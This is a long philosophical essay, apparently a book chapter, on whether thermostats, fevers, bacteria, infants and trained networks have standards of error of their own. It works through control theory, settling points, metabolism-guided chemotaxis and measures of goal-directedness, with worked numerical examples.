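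Fever raises the same ambiguity as the faulty sensor. Raising the target by two degrees has the same effect on the loop as making its sensors read two degrees low, since 39 − T equals 37 − (T − 2). Prostaglandin acts on temperature-sensitive neurons, so we could describe a fever as a sensor fault caused by infection. One reason to call it regulation instead is that fever seems to do some good. Best and Schwartz call it an evolved defence and say that the usual view of it as harmful does not rest on experimental data.

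It is harder to define in control theory when a fever is too high. If the target were 42 °C and the body reached it, the error signal would be zero, just as it is when the body reaches a target of 39 °C. Fever does have a ceiling. *Symptomatic fever management in children* (2021) reports that it rarely reaches 41 °C, partly because the body makes its own fever-reducing substances. A control theorist can therefore call a fever too high when these substances begin to oppose it. This criterion identifies what the body resists, but the ceiling itself could be in the wrong place. If a mutation raised it to 44 °C, nothing in the control loops would mark a fever of 43 °C as too high.

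To say what is wrong with 43 °C, we have to consider the damage it does. *Temperature as a Neglected Variable in Cancer* (2026) reports that damage to cells increases above about 41–42 °C and that injury also depends on how long the heat lasts. Researchers convert an exposure into equivalent minutes at 43 °C, usually dividing its duration by four for each degree below 43 °C. An hour at 42 °C then counts as 15 minutes, and an hour at 39 °C as only 14 seconds. Like Ashby's limits on essential variables, this standard can show that the target itself is wrong.

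The biological standards can also conflict. Natural selection depends on average results, so a strong fever response could spread if it saved twenty animals for every one it killed. A fatal fever might then be doing what it is supposed to do on the historical view, but be wrong on the self-maintenance view because it destroys the organisation that produced it. Both verdicts make sense, but only the self-maintenance view gives a reason to treat the patient.

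On almost every view, heatstroke is a failure, though it need not begin as a malfunction. Imeri (2017), in *Thermoregulation as a non-unified system*, points out that when a marathon runner overheats, the body's cooling mechanisms can be working perfectly at full capacity. The runner is then like a room whose heater works but is too small. Once the heat disturbs the nervous system, it may also impair regulation.

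### Loops with no setpoint

Many physiologists doubt that anything in the body stands for 37 or 39 °C, as we have assumed so far. Ramsay and Woods treat the body's set point as a hypothetical construct, meaning that the body behaves as if it had one. They quote an international commission on thermal physiology, which concluded in 2001 that a central reference signal "obviously does not exist explicitly" in temperature regulation. In an earlier experiment, Carlisle and Ingram changed the temperatures of the spinal cord and the hypothalamus in opposite directions, and the animals produced opposing responses at the same time, which a single controller with one error signal should not do.

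Bechtel and Bich (2024), in *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon*, discuss the physiologist Andrej Romanovsky's alternative, in which several independent loops share control of body temperature. Imeri compares the result to a stick in loose ground, with ropes pulling it in different directions. Each loop starts at its own threshold. Responses that use little energy, such as narrowing the blood vessels in the skin, begin before those that use more, such as shivering, and no central controller is needed to set the order.

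Fever and overheating still differ in this model. In a fever the thresholds shift, while in overheating they stay the same and the extra heat pushes body temperature past them. A reductionist could treat each threshold as a small setpoint, and *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance* (2026) allows that description. But then no single error signal indicates whether the whole body is at the right temperature.

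Steven Byrnes, a researcher who writes about the brain and artificial intelligence, similarly says that the brain's regulation of hunger is certainly feedback control, but has no clear setpoint, comparator or error signal. Certain neurons in the hypothalamus become more active when the stomach is empty, and less active when the gut is full or when fat cells release the hormone leptin. Their activity promotes hunger, reduces heat production and affects pain tolerance. Byrnes uses this example to criticise a series of essays that presents feedback control as a nearly complete theory of the mind. In a note added in July 2026, he points readers to "settling points", which Kent Berridge reviews alongside setpoints in *Motivation concepts in behavioral neuroscience* (2004).

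A settling point is a level that a feedback system reaches without comparing anything with a target. Geary (2018), in *Jack Davis and David Wirtshafter on Settling Points and Parsimony*, explains a model of body weight from 1977 that works this way. In a simplified form, weight W changes at the rate

W′ = g(s − hW)

where s is how strongly the available food stimulates eating, h is the strength of the feedback from body weight, and g determines how quickly weight responds. Weight stops changing when W = s/h. If s is 6 and h is 0.02 per gram, a rat settles at 300 grams. If it is starved down to 250 grams, the feedback falls to 5 and the rat regains the weight once it can eat freely. Tastier food that raises s to 7 moves the settling point to 350 grams, and the rat will return to that weight just as reliably.

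We can rewrite the equation as W′ = gh(s/h − W), which looks like proportional control with a setpoint of s/h. But s measures the appeal of the food and does not specify a weight. Geary says that a setpoint is an input to the system, while a settling point is an output. If we called s/h the rat's target, every change in the food's appeal would change the rat's target weight, and a rat that had settled at 350 grams could never be overweight by its own standard.

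The evidence about body weight is mixed. Rats with damage to one part of the hypothalamus maintain a higher weight, but they stay as light as other rats if their food is unpalatable enough. Geary thinks settling points explain this more easily, but he thinks a changed setpoint better explains why obese people find it so hard to keep weight off. No one has found a neural setpoint for weight, although other loops may well have one, as Yin argues for blood pressure.

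If a loop has no reference signal, a state can't be wrong because it departs from that signal, yet a starving rat is still badly off. Bich and Menatti (2025) observe in *Homeostasis and Health* that cyberneticians modelled the body on devices such as the thermostat, whose user chooses the reference value. The body may have no equivalent of that chosen value, which is easy to overlook when applying the model.

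### Whether the system has to detect the error

If the standard is not a signal inside the system, the system may be unable to use it. Bickhard argues that an error can guide learning only if the system itself can detect it. An observer may know that transplanted magnetic bacteria are swimming toward danger, but the bacteria cannot use that knowledge. He aims this argument partly at theories that base norms on selection, because an organism cannot inspect its ancestors' history to learn what it is supposed to do.

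Ashby's girl who could not feel pain supports Bickhard, since being burned did not teach her to avoid the stove.

Bickhard argues that a system can detect its own errors by anticipating how its activity will turn out. This requires only the system's own signals, which are all it has to go on, since it cannot compare its picture of the world with the world itself. When a frog snaps at a moving speck, its nervous system is prepared for swallowing to follow. If the speck is a pebble, the snap does not lead to the usual result, and the frog's nervous system can register that difference. The snap presupposes that the speck is edible and the outcome shows that it was not, so the frog doesn't need any concept of flies or pebbles to detect the error.

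This is a good account of error detection, but a thermostat could do something similar. Suppose ours predicts that the resident will leave the dial alone when the sensor reads 20. In the 18 °C room she keeps turning the dial up to 22, so the prediction fails and the device subtracts 2 from all later readings. The thermostat has detected and corrected its sensor's bias, but only by learning what satisfies her.

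The failed prediction also doesn't determine what should change. The device could have kept its old calibration and learned to expect her to turn the dial every evening. To learn to correct its calibration instead, it needs an outcome to aim for, such as an untouched dial. On Bickhard's view, outcomes ultimately matter to an organism because of recursive self-maintenance, its capacity to keep itself going by changing what it does. So self-maintenance supplies the standard, and detecting violations of it lets the organism learn from them.

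A person can also be wrong by his own standard without ever finding out, as when a man posts a cheque to the wrong address and dies that night. Bickhard can accept this, since he requires only that errors be detectable. But if a fever kills a patient through damage that nothing in her body can register, the fever still seems to have gone wrong for her.

### Infants who look in the wrong place

Barandiaran and Rama combine self-maintenance with sensitivity to failure. They set three conditions for teleological behaviour, covering how an action begins, continues and ends.

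The goal has to shape the behaviour from the start. If you find a 50-euro note while out walking, you were not walking in order to find it, though you do bend down in order to pick it up. During the action, you must be able to compensate for disturbances and try another way if something blocks the first. The result also has to affect what you do next, so that you move on to something else if you succeed, and adjust, try other means or switch to another goal if you fail.

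The thermostat compensates for the weather but has no other means of heating the room, so if its heater is too weak, its running total keeps growing. A delivery robot that tries the front door, then a neighbour's, then moves on to the next parcel seems to meet all three conditions. Barandiaran and Rama would still say that its purposes come from its designer or user. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, because the goals must also belong to a network of mutually supporting habits that make up the agent's identity.

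Within this network, goals serve other goals. In their example, someone at a party wants ginger ale in a particular glass. He finds none in the fridge or pantry, so he tries a shop and then a café. An error is a lack of coordination among these activities and goals. For instance, reaching for a cupboard handle presupposes that your legs have brought you close enough, and it fails if they haven't.

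Barandiaran and Rama apply this account to the A-not-B error, which the psychologist Jean Piaget described. An experimenter hides a toy in place A, and an infant of 8 to 12 months finds it there. After at least three rounds, the experimenter hides the toy in place B while the infant watches. A few seconds later, the infant reaches for A. The error is more likely after more rounds at A and, up to a point, after a longer delay.

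They explain the mistake as a conflict between the infant's memory of reaching for A and its shorter-lived memory of seeing the toy go into B. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work. Let each round at A add 1 to the pull toward A, and let the sight of the toy at B create a pull of 6 that halves every three seconds. After three rounds, A starts to win after three seconds. After five, it wins in less than one. (This leaves out the finding that the error disappears if the delay is very long.)

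The infant's body also affects the result. Infants do much better if they stand up for the B trials, and they do not make the error reliably when they only have to look rather than reach. In one experiment, infants reached to their left for A, then moved to the other side of the table, where B was on their left, and found the toy by reaching left again.

Infants look at other people more often just after searching in the wrong place, which is some evidence that failure makes a difference to them. But Barandiaran and Rama found no study of how infants deal with obstacles during this task, and little published work on what they do immediately after failing. Psychologists told the researchers privately that some infants go straight to B after failing. That would be good evidence that the infant still wants the toy, but it needs a proper study.

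Another problem with treating error as a lack of coordination is that a conflict shows that something is wrong, but not which part. The infant looks toward B and reaches toward A, much as one sensor reads 20 and the other 18. On Barandiaran and Rama's account, a habit's own goal is to repeat itself, so reaching for A succeeds by that standard. We count the reach as the mistake because the infant wants the toy and the toy is at B. Barandiaran and Rama can reply that the reach is a means to getting the toy, but then the infant's goal identifies the error, and the lack of coordination explains how it came about.

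Reaching for A may not be a mistake in the longer run. Barandiaran and Rama cite work suggesting that infants need this kind of repetition to develop more flexible behaviour, so a reach that fails to find the toy could still help the infant learn to reach.

### How the views judge the cases

| View | Biased thermostat, room at 18 °C | Fatal fever at its target | Heatstroke | Infant reaching for A |
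|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | No error signal | No error signal | Body is above its target | Error when no toy appears |
| Value | Bad for the resident | Bad for the patient | Bad for the patient | Infant misses something it would enjoy |
| Self-maintenance | No standard of its own | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong if habits can ground norms |
| Selection | Wrong if makers kept the design for accuracy | Possibly as it should be | Cooling fails to do its job | Unclear |
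| Observers and users | Wrong for the resident | Wrong for patient and doctor | Wrong for patient and doctor | Not what a rational toy-seeker would do |

None of these views makes the thermostat wrong by its own standard. On the feedback view, the setpoint determines which readings are right or wrong, and the thermostat's reading matches it. On the other views, the room can fail to meet a standard, but that standard belongs to the resident or the maker. Adding another sensor would let the device detect disagreements between readings, but the standard would still belong to the same person.

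On the self-maintenance view, the fatal fever meets all four requirements. The standard sorts temperatures by whether the body can survive them, comes from the body's own organisation, differs from the temperature that the body defends, and matters because the patient dies when it is not met. A critic can accept all this and still deny, as Corti does, that dependence creates a norm, but identifying what has gone wrong doesn't require a user or designer.

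The infant also seems to have a standard of its own, because it wants the toy whether or not the experimenter cares. Its reach can fail to meet that standard. But the infant's survival does not depend on finding the toy, and one failed reach hardly threatens its network of habits. The failure matters only in the sense that the infant cares or feels disappointed, and the self-maintenance view was meant to do without that sense. Yet most people would more readily say that the infant has made a mistake than that the feverish body has. To cover both cases with one standard, a defender of internal normativity would have to show either that the infant's existence depends on goals like finding the toy, or that the feverish body is trying to do something and failing.

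## Does the distinction predict how a system behaves?

Someone who rejects internal normativity can accept that more is at stake for a feverish patient than for a thermostat, and still doubt that the difference ever shows in how a system behaves. We can test this by comparing systems that do the same job by different means. If one of them has a standard of its own, knowing this should help us predict its behavior better than we could from feedback, memory and measured quantities alone.

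### Bacteria guided by their own metabolism

*E. coli* swims and tumbles like Bickhard's bacterium. On the usual account, receptors on its surface detect certain chemicals, and a signalling pathway then makes the cell swim straight or tumble. Metabolism, on this account, builds the receptors and the pathway but does not influence them from moment to moment. Julius Adler supported this account in 1969 by showing that *E. coli* swims toward some chemicals it cannot use as food and ignores some that it can.

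Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, simulated bacteria with no receptors. Each bacterium contains a chemical that helps make more of itself from two resources, one supplying matter and the other energy, and that decays if the resources run out. The chance of tumbling is proportional to the amount of this chemical. A well-fed bacterium therefore tumbles so often that it stays in place, while a hungry one wanders until it finds resources it can use.

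They spread 100 of these bacteria evenly over a square 200 units wide. The bacteria gathered around food. When a second food was available everywhere, the bacteria no longer gathered around the first, because they were well fed wherever they were. When a chemical blocked the metabolism of one of two foods, the bacteria left that food and kept gathering around the other. They also moved away from a poison that interfered with their metabolism, though nothing in them was built to detect it. In the most complicated test, which combined two resources and a poison, the bacteria gathered where their metabolism worked well enough, not where either resource was most abundant.

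Some real bacteria behave like this. *Azospirillum brasilense* ignores chemicals that resemble its food but that it can't metabolise, and it stops approaching a food if something blocks its metabolism of that food.

The two designs should therefore respond differently to chemicals that neither the bacterium nor its ancestors have met.

| New chemical | Bacterium with fixed receptors | Bacterium guided by metabolism |
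|---|---|---|
| Poison that slows metabolism but fits no receptor | Ignores it | Leaves |
| Food it can metabolise but that fits no receptor | Ignores it | Stays |
| Useless chemical that fits a food receptor | Approaches | Ignores it |
| Food too faint to affect metabolism but that fits a receptor | Approaches | Ignores it |
| Poison that does harm without lowering the product | Ignores it, unless a receptor fits | Ignores it |

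Egbert and colleagues simulated only metabolism-guided bacteria, so the column for fixed receptors is based on how receptors work. They also imagine two chemicals that are poisonous separately but nourishing together. A metabolism-guided bacterium would approach the mixture and avoid either chemical alone, while one with fixed receptors would have to evolve special machinery to do the same.

### A norm or a sensor reading

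The metabolism-guided bacterium may seem to respond to what is good for it. Egbert's thesis, *Adaptation from interactions between metabolism and behaviour*, states the rule in the first person, as if the bacterium were speaking: "If I am healthy now, keep doing the same". A later paper by the same three researchers, *Behavioral metabolution*, calls the process an intrinsic evaluation of a new situation.

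But the amount of product explains the whole column for metabolism-guided bacteria, including the failures. Suppose a new poison slowly punctures the cell's membrane but doesn't affect the amount of product until the cell bursts. The bacterium will stay in the poison until it dies, because its behaviour follows the amount of product even when that no longer matches what is good for the bacterium.

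Egbert and colleagues also note that self-production is not strictly necessary for the behaviour, and that a simpler reaction would reproduce much of it. We could put the chemicals in a vial on a battery-powered robot and let the amount of product control how often the robot turns. The robot would move towards the same foods and away from the same poisons, but nothing in the vial would help keep it in existence.

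A defender can answer that the norm explains why this is a good quantity for the bacterium to measure. *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran and Egbert, 2013) distinguishes the processes that establish norms from those that produce norm-following behaviour. In these terms, the robot behaves as if it followed a norm that nothing in it establishes. This difference has observable consequences. If the food runs out for good, the robot keeps roaming and the bacterium falls apart. But we could predict both outcomes from knowing which parts depend on which, without adding that the bacterium ought to eat.

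### Where the receptor does better

Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, compared the two designs directly. His model has two main quantities, the food available to the bacterium and the product of its metabolism. The bacterium dies if the product runs out and bursts if too much builds up. He added the bursting so that eating as fast as possible would not always be best. He tested four rules for moving toward more food or less, tuned each for survival, and started the bacteria from many combinations of food and product.

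| What controls the movement | Rank by starting conditions survived |
|---|---|
| A switch between the amount of food and the product's rate of change | 1 |
| The product's rate of change | 2 |
| The amount of food, as with a fixed receptor | 3 |
| The amount of product | 4 |

The receptor rule steers toward a food level of 1.12 whatever the bacterium's condition. If a nearly starved bacterium starts where food is plentiful, the rule moves it away toward 1.12, which is too little food for it to recover. The product rule instead keeps steering the bacterium toward more food until the product nears its target of 4, and by then there is so much food that the bacterium cannot get away before it bursts.

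Responding to the product's rate of change avoids both mistakes, because that rate depends on the food and the product together. But it leaves some bacteria barely alive, because the rule doesn't correct a product level that is low but steady. The switch uses this rule while the product level is low and the receptor rule once the product level has recovered.

The product rule responds to the bacterium's own condition, but it did not beat the receptor. Egbert warns, however, that the order of those two might change with different settings. Taking account of both quantities mattered more than responding to one's own condition. Egbert needed a standard of survival to tune and score the rules, but the bacteria's movements follow from the rules themselves.

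### Two networks with perfect scores

Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, describes evolved systems that are even harder to tell apart. Her simulated creatures move left or right under falling blocks and must catch those one unit wide and avoid those three units wide. Each has a network with at most two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements, which starts with no connections. Fifty populations evolved separately for 60,000 generations, and 13 reached a perfect score.

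Six of the 13 networks evolved recurrent connections, which feed activity back to earlier elements. In a feedforward network, signals travel only toward the motors. Integrated information theory measures this kind of difference with Φ. Φ is roughly the information a system specifies about its own past and future states that would be lost if the system were cut at its weakest point. A feedforward network has a Φ of zero because at least one part is not affected by the rest. In one of the recurrent networks, two hidden elements affect each other, so the pair has a Φ above zero.

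Albantakis calls that pair a causally autonomous entity, but she does not claim that it has goals of its own. She treats integration as a precondition for such goals, and says it is "still a long way" from her creatures to agents that have them. So the experiment shows at most that the integrated network meets a precondition for purpose that the feedforward network fails.

We can't distinguish the creatures by their scores alone. Creatures with equal scores can still use different strategies, but the strategies don't reveal whose goals they serve. Albantakis concludes that we have to ask what a system is as well as what it does. We can accept that, since we also had to open the thermostat to find its dial. But when we open the network, we find only its connections. Someone who accepts the value of Φ can still deny that it is relevant to whose goals these are, and watching how the creatures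 respond to more falling blocks will not settle that disagreement.

Integration does help predict what a network can remember when elements are scarce. A signal passing down a chain of four elements is gone after a few steps, while two elements that keep switching each other on can hold it indefinitely. So a network this small can keep a trace of an event from ten steps ago only if it contains a loop. Without a loop, the event can still affect what the creature does now, because it influenced earlier moves that changed the creature's position under the block. Albantakis reports that a harder task, which needed more memory, led to more integrated networks. This prediction is useful, but it concerns memory, which the reductive view already includes.

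### Information a system needs to survive

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, propose a measure that depends directly on survival. They count information about the environment as meaningful for a system if the system needs it to go on existing. To measure this, they choose a period and calculate how viable the system is at the end of it. Then they return to the start, scramble the correlations between the system and its environment, and run the same dynamics again. The value of the information is the resulting loss of viability:

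ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled)

For V they use negative entropy,

V = Σ *p*(x) log₂ *p*(x)

where *p*(x) is the probability that the system ends up in state x. V is at its maximum of zero when the system is certain to be in one particular state, and falls as the probability spreads over more states. They chose this measure because an organism stays alive in only a tiny fraction of the ways its atoms could be arranged.

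Moving rocks to different fields has hardly any effect on how many crumble within a year. A hurricane needs a warm ocean and a cool atmosphere, but it lasts about as long if we move it to another place with both. Information therefore has little value for either. Birds that store food and remember where are more likely to die if we put them in random forests, because their memories no longer match where the food is.

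For a small example, suppose there is food on the left or the right with equal probability, and an animal remembers which. It lives if it goes to the right place and dies if it does not. Let being alive count as one state, and being dead as eight equally likely states, because a body can decay in many ways. With its memory intact, the animal certainly lives, so V = 0. With its memory scrambled, it has a one-half chance of being alive and a one-sixteenth chance of being in each dead state:

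V = ½ log₂ ½ + 8 × (1/16) log₂ (1/16) = −0.5 − 2 = −2.5

So ΔV is 2.5 bits, although the memory contains only one bit. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also imagine that such an animal carries 1,000 more bits about its surroundings that don't affect its survival. To separate these from the one bit that does, they look for the scrambling that destroys the most information without reducing viability.

The result depends heavily on how we count states, as we can see by adding a mutant that remembers where the food is and always goes to the other side.

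| Measure of viability | ΔV, animal that goes to the food | ΔV, mutant that goes the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Negative entropy, eight dead states | +2.5 | −0.5 |
| Negative entropy, one dead state | +1 | +1 |
| Probability of being alive | +0.5 | −0.5 |

If death is a single state, certain death has entropy as low as certain survival, so the memory that kills the mutant appears valuable. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that low entropy does not guarantee survival, and mention the probability of staying in a viable set of states as an alternative. But someone then has to specify which states are viable.

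### Whether viability is a norm

Kolchinsky and Wolpert criticise other theories for letting a scientist impose a goal from outside, but they admit that a scientist also chooses the viability function in theirs. They defend this choice by saying that viability applies to every physical system, and that almost any other goal requires a system to keep existing. Those are good reasons for a scientist to use the measure, but they don't show that the standard belongs to the system.

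Kolchinsky and Wolpert hope it may be possible to derive viability from the states that a system's dynamics lead to. Egbert's model suggests a difficulty, because at many food levels his bacterium has both a stable living state and stable dead ones. We can work out from the equations which starting points lead to each state, but not that the living state is the right one.

Measuring viability also gives odd results for self-sacrifice, which was already a problem for the self-maintenance view. A honeybee that detects an intruder, stings it and dies would have lived longer if we had scrambled its information about the intruder. That information therefore has negative value, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert describe systems with negative values as behaving pathologically. A defender of the viability measure can use the colony's survival instead, but has to choose to do so.

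Even so, the measure, unlike a setpoint, predicts what will happen to a system if we cut it off from information about its surroundings, and the prediction differs between a bacterium and a thermostat. This is probably the best argument that the distinction between systems with and without a stake in their own activity predicts behaviour. But the prediction depends on whether the system needs the information to survive, which a reductionist can count as a physical fact.

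In 2023, Randall Beer and Di Paolo examined precariousness in the Game of Life, a world simple enough to know completely. On its grid, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. They distinguished several kinds of fragility in the glider, a pattern of five live cells that rebuilds itself one square further along a diagonal every four steps.

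We can work out one such disturbance by hand. We can draw a glider as a row of three live cells, with a fourth above the right-hand end and a fifth diagonally above and to the left of the fourth. If we delete the topmost cell, the other four turn into a ring of six cells within three steps, and the ring never moves. So we can say exactly which disturbances the glider survives. This is useful to know, but it follows from the rules of the game, which do not make travelling any better than standing still.

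Critics such as Barandiaran and Moreno complained that early cybernetics reduced purpose to outward behaviour. In *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition*, Šekrst (2026) replies that cybernetics has always had internal norms, because a system reorganises itself when one of Ashby's essential variables passes its limit. She defines norms functionally, as viability constraints that trigger reorganisation when violated, and leaves open where they come from.

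Šekrst's examples come from fungi, which grow as networks of fine threads and have no nervous system. In one experiment, Fukasawa, Savoury and Boddy let a wood-decaying fungus grow from one block of wood to another, then moved the original block to fresh soil. New threads grew mainly from the side that had faced the second block. Šekrst says she knows of no independent replication, and that this side may simply have carried more fragments able to regrow. Still, she thinks memory consists in a lasting physical bias of this kind.

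In another experiment, researchers warmed 19 soil fungi to 35 °C and later to 40 °C. Eight grew better at 40 °C than fungi that hadn't been warmed earlier. In some fast-growing species, the effect had a half-life of about five or six hours. At that rate, about 4 to 6% of it would remain after a day.

These results are decent evidence for memory in the broad sense, but the idea of a norm doesn't help predict them. It doesn't imply that eight species rather than 19 would benefit, or that the benefit would fade within hours. Šekrst's definition also makes the norm depend on what triggers reorganisation. By that definition, the Homeostat violated a norm whenever a magnet passed 45 degrees, but it is hard to say that Ashby's girl who could not feel pain violated one when she leaned on the stove, since nothing in her reorganised.

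### Measures that use no norms

Other researchers measure goal-directedness or agency without any standard of viability. In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Zachary Kenton and colleagues propose a causal test that counts a system as an agent if it would change its way of acting if its actions affected the world differently. If a thermostat's heater is swapped for a cooler, the thermostat still switches the device on in a cold room and makes the room colder, so by itself it fails the test. A thermostat together with an engineer who would notice and rewire it passes. The Homeostat passes without an engineer, since its switches stepped to a new setting whenever Ashby reversed a connection.

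In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how well one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it is pursuing a particular goal. For each level of success at the goal, they find the most random way of acting that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes as little as possible beyond the goal. They then compare the one that best predicts the system's behavior with random guessing.

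Suppose that a thermostat has to choose between heating and not heating, and one choice always serves the proposed goal of 20 °C. If it makes the right choice with probability *p*, its score per choice is

1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

A thermostat that is always right scores 1 bit, and one that chooses at random scores zero. One that is right nine times in ten scores 0.53, but so does one that is right only one time in ten, because the measure allows for any level of success, however low. We can predict the thermostat that is usually wrong well by supposing that it avoids 20 °C.

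The score therefore measures how closely a system's choices are connected with a goal, not how well the system achieves it. The thermostat whose sensor reads two degrees high would score better for a goal of 18 °C than for one of 20 °C. This correctly predicts what the thermostat will do, but leaves out the resident's complaint that the room is colder than the 20 °C they set.

In this version of the measure, someone has to propose the goal before calculating the score. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness depends on the observer, which is close to the view that observers assign purposes. However, once we have fixed the goal and the choices, the score does not depend on the observer.

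Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, divide systems by how far their models reach into the future. They use the free energy principle, which describes self-organising systems as reducing the mismatch between what their models predict and what they sense. Some systems reduce only the present mismatch, while others also compare the likely results of actions they have not taken. Beni and Friston reserve human-like agency for systems that plan in this way. On this account, a goal is an intended future state that may never come about, so Beni and Friston can explain a system's failure to reach it without mentioning survival.

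### Sorting a thermostat, a bacterium and a trained network

These tests give different answers even in simple cases. The table shows the results for an ordinary thermostat, a bacterium swimming toward food, and a trained network whose weights no longer change.

| Test | Thermostat | Bacterium | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues: would it act differently if its actions had other effects? | No, unless we include its engineer | Its lineage would; one bacterium might not | Only if it can still adapt, or if we include its training |
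| MacDermott and colleagues: does a goal predict its choices? | Yes, very well | Partly, since its tumbles are random | Yes, if it learned the task well |
| Beni and Friston: does it plan? | No | Probably not | Only if it compares possible futures |
| Albantakis: are its parts integrated? | Not if its circuit runs one way | Probably, since its reactions feed back on one another | Not if it is feedforward |
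| Kolchinsky and Wolpert: does it need information to survive? | No | Yes | Not in the short run |

Only the survival test clearly favours the bacterium over both machines. The bacterium may well come last on the test of how well a goal predicts choices, and a network could rank above it on the test for planning. The survival test's predictions concern only what a system will do and whether it will last, so they cannot show that the test also measures whether success matters to the system. A defender of internal normativity who calls survival the right test because it alone measures this is assuming the claim in dispute.

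The verdict on the network also depends on what we count as its environment and how long we measure. Suppose that its users delete any network that keeps giving bad answers. If we count the users as part of its environment and measure over a year, scrambling the network's information about the world makes its answers worse and gets it deleted, so that information has a high value by Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure. The same is true of a thermostat that its owner would replace for misreading the temperature. Over a single afternoon, the value is close to zero for both.

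## Does the distinction help anyone build anything?

An engineer who wants a machine to last has to know what it depends on, but doesn't have to believe that it ought to last. Internal normativity is therefore useful in practice only if an engineer would do something differently because the standard is the machine's own. Engineers already find faults and correct badly trained systems, mostly without asking what purposes the machines have. The most likely exceptions are designs by researchers who set out to give machines needs.

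### Finding faults

Fault detection compares a measurement with a model's prediction and raises an alarm when the difference, called the residual, passes a threshold. The thermostat with the biased sensor reads 20 °C when the model predicts 18 °C from the heat supplied, so the residual is 2 degrees.

Residuals are rarely zero even when nothing is broken, because people open doors, the sun warms the walls and sensors are noisy. Suppose a healthy system's residual follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of half a degree, and the device makes one independent check an hour.

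| Alarm threshold | False alarms | Chance that one check catches a 2 °C sensor bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | about one a day | 98% |
| 1.5 °C | about one every 15 days | 84% |
| 2 °C | about one every 22 months | 50% |

A resident who pays for every repair visit may choose a threshold of 2 °C, since a lasting bias has only a 1 in 32 chance of escaping five checks in a row. A pharmacist with the same equipment in a vaccine store may accept a false alarm every day, because an hour at the wrong temperature could spoil the stock. The right threshold depends on how bad a missed fault is compared with a wasted visit, and for whom. The resident or the pharmacist makes that judgment, and the device stores the resulting number.

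An alarm on a baby's incubator is a better case for internal normativity. Its designer sets the limits by what harms the baby, regardless of what is convenient for hospital staff. But that standard is internal to the baby, not the incubator. The designer can also set the limits from medical data on harmful temperatures, without deciding whether the harm violates a norm.

Some machines compensate for faults as well as detecting them. Gonos (2012), in *Bio-inspired adaptive sensing*, starts from the observation that animals perceive relative levels and shows that homeostatic mechanisms in a robot's sensory cells can make up for partial sensor failure. In a simple version of the idea, a light sensor adjusts its gain until its average output is 100. The gain doubles if dirt halves the signal, but it also doubles if someone dims the lights by half, so the target of 100 doesn't determine which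 change is a fault. Adjusting for dimmer light wouldn't matter in a robot that only has to find the brightest part of a room, but it would make a light meter's readings wrong.

### A robot with its vision reversed

Di Paolo, who later proposed adaptivity as a source of norms, built a simulated robot that recovers after its left and right vision are swapped. *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* describes the robot's controller, a network of artificial neurons in which a neuron's connections change when its activity leaves its own bounds. Over many simulated generations, he selected robots that approached a series of lights while keeping their neurons within bounds.

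He then swapped the left and right sides. A robot that used to turn toward a lamp on its left now turned away from it. In most cases the neurons' activity also went outside its bounds, so the connections began to change. After a long period of failure, the robots approached the lights again. They also recovered from large changes to the strength of their sensors and motors.

This is Ashby's ultrastability applied to each neuron separately. It is useful to engineers because they don't have to foresee every fault if a controller relearns whenever its internal signals leave their usual range. But the rule for changing connections depends only on a neuron's activity, not on lamps. It restores light-seeking because selection favoured robots whose neurons stayed within that range as they approached lamps. In the cases where swapping the eyes did not disturb the neurons, a robot could presumably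 have gone on avoiding lamps, failing by Di Paolo's standard but not by its own internal one.

*Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes* (2010) takes the model in another direction, considering whether a loss of internal stability could be a general way for an adapted system to switch between patterns of behaviour. A robot that switched this way would not have to relearn everything each time it returned to an earlier situation. This is still a question about triggers and connections, and an engineer could test it without deciding who owns the standard.

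In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) criticise earlier designs of this kind as working from the outside in, because researchers built systems to keep some arbitrary value within a range and called that value "homeostatic", although leaving the range did the system no harm. At most, the designer's selection procedure removed the failures from a simulated population. By this criticism, the robot's bounds are not its own, just as the 45-degree limit was not the Homeostat's own.

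### Reward as a return to a setpoint

In reinforcement learning, a designer normally specifies the reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, instead derive it from the state of the body. They define drive as the distance between an internal state and its setpoint, and reward as the fall in drive. In the simplest case, with one internal variable *h* and a setpoint *h\**,

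D(*h*) = |*h\** − *h*|

reward = D(before) − D(after)

If the setpoint is 100 and a meal takes an animal from 80 to 90, its drive falls from 20 to 10 and the reward is +10. If the setpoint is 70, the same meal raises its drive from 10 to 20, and the reward is −10. The food and the bodily change are identical in both cases. The apparent norm about eating is just the setpoint, so anyone who can edit the setpoint can reverse the norm.

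The full theory handles several variables at once and uses a nonlinear scale, so that food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal. If drive is the square of the distance from a setpoint of 100, going from 80 to 90 gives a reward of 400 − 100 = 300, while going from 90 to 100 gives only 100.

Keramati and Gutkin also prove that maximising reward amounts to staying near the setpoint, provided that later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ below 1, the total reward is

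D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

where D₀ is the drive at the start and the other terms are the drives that follow. Making the total as large as possible therefore means making the later drives as small as possible. Without discounting, only the first and last states matter. Let the setpoint be 100 again, and go back to plain distance. A robot at 80 can charge straight to 100, or it can first run down to 20 and then charge to 100. Undiscounted, both routes earn 20. If γ is 0.9, the direct route still earns 20, but the detour earns −60 + 0.9 × 80 = 12. So an engineer who left out discounting would have built a robot with no reason to avoid nearly going flat. This is a practical lesson, and it holds wherever the setpoint came from.

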